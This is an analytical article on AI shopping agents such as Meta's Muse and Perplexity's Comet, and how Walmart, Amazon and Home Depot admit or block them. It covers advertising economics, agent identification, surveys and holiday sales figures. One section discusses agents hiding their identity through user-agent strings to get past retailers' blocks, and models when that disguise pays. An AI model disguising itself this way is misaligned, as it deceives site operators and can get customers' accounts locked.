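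Perplexity responds that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to dig.watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a customer using Comet is shopping on Amazon with better software, not going through another business. In a filing that RetailWire quoted, Perplexity called the lawsuit "a bald attempt by Amazon to block its own customers".

Much of the disagreement is over whether a shopping agent is more like a neighbor doing a favor or a separate business. Amazon would have no reason to care if a man asked his neighbor to order cat food from his account. But Meta has millions of users, runs the computers their agents work on and can influence which shops those agents try first. That gives it much more power over Amazon's sales than a neighbor or an ordinary browser has. An agent that runs entirely on the customer's computer, with a model the customer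 picked, would be closer to the neighbor.

Agents do sometimes choose badly, which gives the argument about mistakes some support. Amazon could also fairly worry that an agent might leak a stored password. But these are arguments against insecure agents, and a retailer could respond by offering a safer connection, as Walmart did, instead of refusing all agents.

Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass its personalized pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Huxiu reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has told investors that few people order through outside agents and that the experience isn't yet good enough. That may well be true now, but it's hard for the experience to improve at Amazon while the company blocks the agents.

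Walmart lets agents in to give customers choice and to reach more of them. It wants customers to shop "through the apps and agents they choose", according to Rijo. John Furner, the chief executive, said Walmart wants to be available through the agents customers choose, with customers staying in control. Huxiu gives the example of a person who gets a meal plan in a fitness app and has an agent buy a week of ingredients. That customer might never open a Walmart page, so Walmart gets the order only if the agent can reach its store. Walmart also has more to gain than Amazon because it is weaker in online shopping.

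### Advertising and customer data

Amazon's advertising services earned about $68.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu. Brands pay Amazon to display their products prominently, such as near the top of search results. If Muse reads the results and shows its user only one kettle, the user may never see the ads.

Walmart's advertising business is much smaller. Walmart reported about $4.4 billion in advertising revenue worldwide for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, less than 1% of its total revenue, compared with roughly a tenth at Amazon. The business has grown since then, and advertising is more profitable than groceries, so agents could hurt Walmart too, though Amazon has much more to lose.

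A simple calculation shows why the same agent can be good for one retailer and bad for another. Suppose agents bring a retailer N new orders and replace D orders that customers would otherwise have placed on its website. Let M be the profit on an order before advertising, F the fee the retailer pays the agent's maker, and A the advertising income lost when an agent replaces a person. Then

gain = N × (M − F) − D × (A + F).

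This example uses 100 new orders and 100 replaced ones, with a profit (M) of $3 and a fee (F) of $1 per order. At a retailer like Amazon, where advertising is worth a tenth of revenue, the advertising income (A) on a $40 order is $4, and the retailer would lose $300. At Walmart's share, A is about $0.25, and the retailer would gain $75. The profit and fee are invented, and the calculation assumes that agents eliminate all the advertising income on an order, which is probably too pessimistic.

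If the fee, F, rose to $2 in the example, the retailer like Walmart would lose $125 instead of gaining $75. PYMNTS found that 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents, but it is unclear whether Walmart pays Meta anything for orders from Muse.

Retailers can also lose sales by refusing agents. If Amazon blocks Muse and the customer has it buy the kettle from Walmart instead, Amazon loses the order. N grows as more people shop through agents, which is a good reason to take Saunders's prediction seriously.

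Agents also complicate ad billing. Amazon wrote in its complaint that advertisers pay "only for legitimate human impressions", so it has to detect automated visits and leave them out of the bill. If a disguised agent loads a page with a sponsored blender, Amazon may charge the blender's maker for an ad no person saw. An agent that identified itself would be easy to exclude, so the billing problem is a better argument for requiring identification than for keeping agents out.

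Amazon also learns less about shoppers when they use outside agents. When a customer compares kettles on its site, Amazon can use that record to improve its recommendations and sell better-targeted ads, but it may get no such record from Muse. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon doesn't want to be "the back end of the internet" and will fight to remain the "front door".

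Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, but the company also has a financial reason to keep Muse out. That reason would remain even if agents became perfectly safe, so better security alone probably wouldn't get Muse into Amazon's store.

### How an agent proves its identity, and why it might hide it

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to describe itself. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity centered on Perplexity's decision not to use a string that revealed an AI agent was active. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed Comet's string after Amazon blocked it.

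An agent can identify itself with a user-agent string, but any program can send the word "Muse". Stronger proof requires something an impostor doesn't have, such as the secret key used to sign requests in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, or credentials that the retailer issued to a registered agent. Neither identifies the customer, who still has to sign in, so Home Depot's conditions call for two separate proofs. Even both proofs together don't guarantee that the agent understood the customer's request.

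Retailers can also look for signs of automation, such as a visitor that reads a page in half a second or connects from a data center. Comet is harder to detect by its connection because it runs on the customer's own computer and uses the customer's home internet address.

Disguising an agent mainly gets it into shops that would otherwise block it, and may also let it avoid limits on how many pages it can load. The one legitimate reason for a disguise is that a shop could show agents higher prices or worse offers than it shows people. Walmart's promise of equal prices partly addresses that concern.

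Whether disguise pays depends partly on how the shop treats honest agents. Let V be the value of getting in disguised, p the chance of being caught, C the cost of being caught, and H the value of identifying itself honestly. Disguise pays when

(1 − p) × V − p × C > H.

Suppose V is 10, C is 20 and p is 25%. The left side is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. An agent does better in disguise if the shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, since H is then zero, but clearly does better being honest if the shop admits honest agents on terms that make H equal to 8. A shop that blocks all agents would have to catch more than a third of the disguised ones to make hiding unprofitable. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves would therefore probably work better if Amazon admitted some of the agents that complied.

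Disguised agents also cause problems for customers. The agent's orders are mixed with the customer's own, and the shop's fraud checks might lock the account, leaving the customer to explain that the suspicious activity came from their own software.

### Is Walmart open and Amazon closed?

Walmart and Amazon both require agents to have permission, so the usual contrast between an open Walmart and a closed Amazon is only partly right. Walmart invites agents into its beta, and Amazon objects to "unauthorized" agents, which implies that it could authorize some. The table compares the three retailers' policies.

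| | Walmart | Home Depot | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent needs | An invitation to the Gateway, and compliance with the agent terms | Proof of its own and its customer's identity | Amazon's permission |
| Published way to ask for access | Yes, a beta page | Unclear | Unclear |
| Muse | Shops through the Gateway | In talks in October | Blocked since September |
| An agent somebody built at home | Needs an invitation for the Gateway; the website may be possible | Possibly, if it can prove who it is | Refused without permission |

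Walmart is more open than Amazon to Muse's users, who can buy paper towels at Walmart but not at Amazon. Someone with a homemade agent may see little difference between the two until Walmart ends its invitation-only period. Home Depot's policy could turn out to be the most open of the three, because any agent can in principle meet a rule about identity without being chosen. That depends on which proofs of identity Home Depot accepts. If only large companies can supply them, the homemade agent couldn't shop there either.

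Walmart also has some of Amazon's reasons to be selective. It has its own assistant, Sparky, sells advertising and benefits from learning what customers look at. Its published grounds for blocking don't seem to cover an agent that follows all the terms but regularly tells customers that Target is cheaper. During an invitation-only beta, however, Walmart could simply not invite that agent. A better test of Walmart's openness will be whether it eventually publishes its approval criteria and admits agents that send some of their customers elsewhere.

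## Whether shoppers want agents to buy for them

Allowing agents to shop brings Walmart new orders only if customers want to use them, and how many do depends on what the agent does. An agent can help with choosing by finding and comparing products, and the customer then buys one in the usual way. It can help with checkout by filling the cart or placing the order once the customer has agreed to it. It can also choose and buy a product without asking, under permission the customer gave earlier, such as a spending limit.

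One order can involve more than one of these. If Muse picks a coffee, fills the cart and waits for its user to tap "yes", it has helped with both choosing and checkout. An agent that buys without asking would have the coffee delivered even if the customer ignored their phone all day.

### What happened when Walmart sold inside ChatGPT

From November 2025, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*, a short news report. For other products, users had to click through to Walmart's website. In March 2026, Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, was three times lower for products sold in the chat, as PPC Land reported. If 3 in 100 people who clicked through bought something, only about 1 in 100 did so in the chat. (The 3 is invented, since the actual rates are unclear.)

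The comparison probably overstates the harm done by the chat checkout, because the two groups of products were different and people who click through to a shop have already shown some interest in buying.

It also tested only help with checkout, because the customer still chose the product and pressed the button to buy it. EMARKETER reported when Walmart announced the partnership that the first version left out fresh food, so it couldn't show whether people would reorder items such as bananas this way.

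Walmart then replaced Instant Checkout with its own Sparky-powered app. The Paypers reported that the app syncs a customer's cart between ChatGPT and Walmart, and that Walmart was discussing a similar arrangement for Claude with Anthropic. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Danker expected the new version to bring "additive" sales.

Walmart doesn't appear to have published a conversion rate for the new version. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) gives the closest later figure: shoppers who use Sparky spend 40% more per order. That figure covers Sparky in general, and people with a long shopping list may be more likely to ask it for help.

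Shoppers continued to buy through ChatGPT at other shops. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, shows that ChatGPT placed 18% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the week to 29 November, using OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol. Part of the problem may therefore have been specific to Walmart, whose regular customers already have an app with items in the cart.

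### What shoppers tell surveys

Survey results vary widely, largely because the surveys cover different kinds of help. The research firm Gartner (2026) asked Americans about letting AI narrow their choices and about letting it decide. EMARKETER's report on the ChatGPT partnership included polls by YouGov, and its *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) covered a survey by Impact. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gave figures on trust. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* reported an Australian survey by Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers.

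| What people said | Kind of help | Sample and date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They trust AI's recommendations | Choosing | 501 Australians, reported November 2026 | 78% | Dynamic Business |
| They plan to use AI in holiday shopping | Mostly choosing | US consumers, reported September 2026 | 69% | EMARKETER |
| They would let AI narrow their choice of household supplies | Choosing | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | 31% | Gartner |
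| They would probably let an agent buy, if it guaranteed the best price | Checkout or buying without asking | US adults, August 2025 | 42% | EMARKETER |
| They trust AI to handle transactions for them | Checkout or buying without asking | Adults, reported November 2026 | 23% | Wahba |
| They would let AI make the purchase decision | Closest to buying without asking | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | 11% at most | Gartner |

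The 11% was the highest share Gartner found for lower-risk goods such as household supplies and personal care. It represents only about 35 people. If Gartner's sample was random, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 322) ≈ 3.4 percentage points,

so the true figure is probably between 8% and 14%. That is still far below YouGov's 42%.

The wording explains much of the gap. YouGov promised respondents the best possible price, and the 42% includes people who were only "somewhat" likely to accept. Some of them may have imagined an agent buying a product they had already picked, whereas Gartner asked about handing over the decision. YouGov ran its poll five months earlier, so growing familiarity with AI can't explain why its figure is higher.

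No agent can guarantee the best price today, partly because Amazon blocks some of them. On the Gateway, an agent gets Walmart's price, which may not be the lowest. Gartner's figure is therefore the better guide to how many people would let an agent buy detergent without asking them first, while YouGov's suggests that many more would if the agent reliably saved them money.

Poor experiences with AI may also hold people back. Gartner surveyed another 846 US consumers in November and December 2025. Of those who had used AI for a recent purchase, 54% said they had to double-check everything it told them, and 62% said its information had wasted their time. Agents have improved since then, so a new survey might find fewer complaints.

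### Visits and orders in the 2026 holiday season

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% over the previous year's Cyber Monday. These visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. Adobe counts people who clicked on a link, so these are mostly shoppers who used AI to help them choose. This fits Walmart's experience in ChatGPT, since many people seem happy to choose with AI and then pay on the retailer's site. The higher purchase rate may also arise because people who ask an AI about a particular blender are closer to buying one than the average visitor.

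Salesforce, which uses a much broader measure, forecast before the holiday that AI would influence $75.8 billion of worldwide online sales in Cyber Week, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). Salesforce expected AI-influenced sales to grow by only 13%, although it found that retail traffic from AI had roughly doubled. Most of the influence therefore probably comes from older tools, such as product recommendations on retailers' own websites.

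Afterwards, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that brands with their own shopping agents had grown sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. Salesforce had forecast that these brands would grow seven times as fast as others. Neither comparison shows that the agents caused the growth, because successful brands may be quicker to buy new software.

Forter, which counts only orders that an agent placed, recorded 197 times as many on its network between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is so large mainly because there were few such orders in 2025. Shopify reported that sales through AI agents were 3.3 times those of last Black Friday, but gave no dollar amount (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). The two companies probably started from different baselines and may define an agent sale differently.

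Agents still account for a tiny share of all shopping. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts it below 1% of transactions. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) gives 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. But Forter's averages are $218 for an agent order and $98 for a direct purchase, which would make 0.4% of transactions worth about 0.9% of the value, so Huxiu's two percentages must describe different sets of orders or contain a mistake.

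*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse uses, recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days in 2025, which would make the agents' share about 0.05%. That total includes many payments that nobody would use a shopping agent for, and the agent figure probably leaves out Muse's orders at Walmart, which seem to be charged to the customer's card on file.

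Even these small numbers overstate how often agents buy without asking. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the week to 29 November, and Meta requires it to get approval for every purchase. None of these companies reported how many orders went through without any approval, and Walmart doesn't appear to have published any count of Gateway orders.

Low use is only weak evidence that people don't want agents to buy for them. Muse was less than three months old and available in three countries, and the largest online shop in the United States blocked it. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said people who had used agents "seem to be coming back". Data on repeat orders over a year would be much better evidence than use during one weekend of discounts.

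### What merchants expect

*The Agent Advantage*, a report by PYMNTS's research arm, found that 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. A separate report found that 15% have product data ready for agents. It is unclear how many merchants took part in either report or who sponsored it, so both percentages are rough guides.

It is reasonable to expect a fee, because Muse is free for most users and expensive to run, and Landymore writes that Meta hopes to cover the cost with transaction fees. The form of the fee would affect which purchases merchants welcome. A flat $1 fee would take 5% of a $20 grocery order but less than 0.5% of a $218 order. A commission of a few percent would take the same share of both, though groceries usually leave less profit to pay it from.

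Merchants are also unsure what they would get for the money. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper who finds a retailer through an agent and then buys somewhere else. The retailer sees the agent's visit but can't connect it to a sale. An order through the Gateway avoids this problem because Walmart records which agent placed it.

Poor product data hasn't stopped agents from buying. In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, up from 15% in the week of 7 September, before Muse arrived. A small shop can therefore get orders from Muse without preparing anything, though the agent may make more mistakes than it would with well-labeled data.

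### Which purchases suit an agent

Luca Cian, a business professor at the University of Virginia, found that people trust AI recommendations more for practical goods, such as paper towels, food and cleaning supplies, than for clothes and other matters of taste, Huxiu reported. This favors Walmart, which sells a lot of groceries. In January 2026, Danker described the promise of agents as sending customers detergent before they run out, but said Walmart was "not quite there yet", in remarks that Constellation Research published.

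The commentator in Huxiu's Black Friday article takes the opposite view, arguing that buying paper towels takes a minute, so an agent saves almost no time, whereas choosing a $2,000 computer or planning a trip abroad can take hours. The high average value of agent orders supports this, but travel, at $509 per order, raises the average, and 26% of the agent orders on Forter's network were under $50.

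Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of help. An agent can save hours of research on a computer and still ask before buying it, since approving the order takes only a minute. Skipping the approval saves that minute and no more. It is worthwhile when

v > p × L,

where v is what the customer would pay to avoid the interruption, p is the chance of a mistake that they would have caught, and L is what such a mistake would cost them. Suppose v is $0.50. For a repeat order of detergent, with a 2% chance of a mistake that costs $10, p × L is $0.20, so the customer should let the agent buy it. For a computer, with a 5% chance of a mistake that costs $150, it is $7.50, and the agent should ask. These numbers are invented, but repeat purchases should generally have a low p, because the customer has already picked the product once, and cheap ones have a low L.

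A small spending limit suits these purchases because it caps L. If Walmart's limit applies to each order, a $50 limit would have covered about a quarter of the agent orders on Forter's network, and a $200 limit would have covered 72%. The higher limit would interrupt customers less often, but it would also let through many orders worth reviewing. A customer who mainly wants detergent and coffee to arrive on time could start at $50 with little downside.

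Price is only a rough guide to which purchases are safe, since a $45 sweater fits under the same limit as the detergent. Walmart's published controls don't seem to include a limit by product type, so for now the customer would have to tell the agent to buy only household basics without asking. Muse would still ask about every order, whatever the limit.
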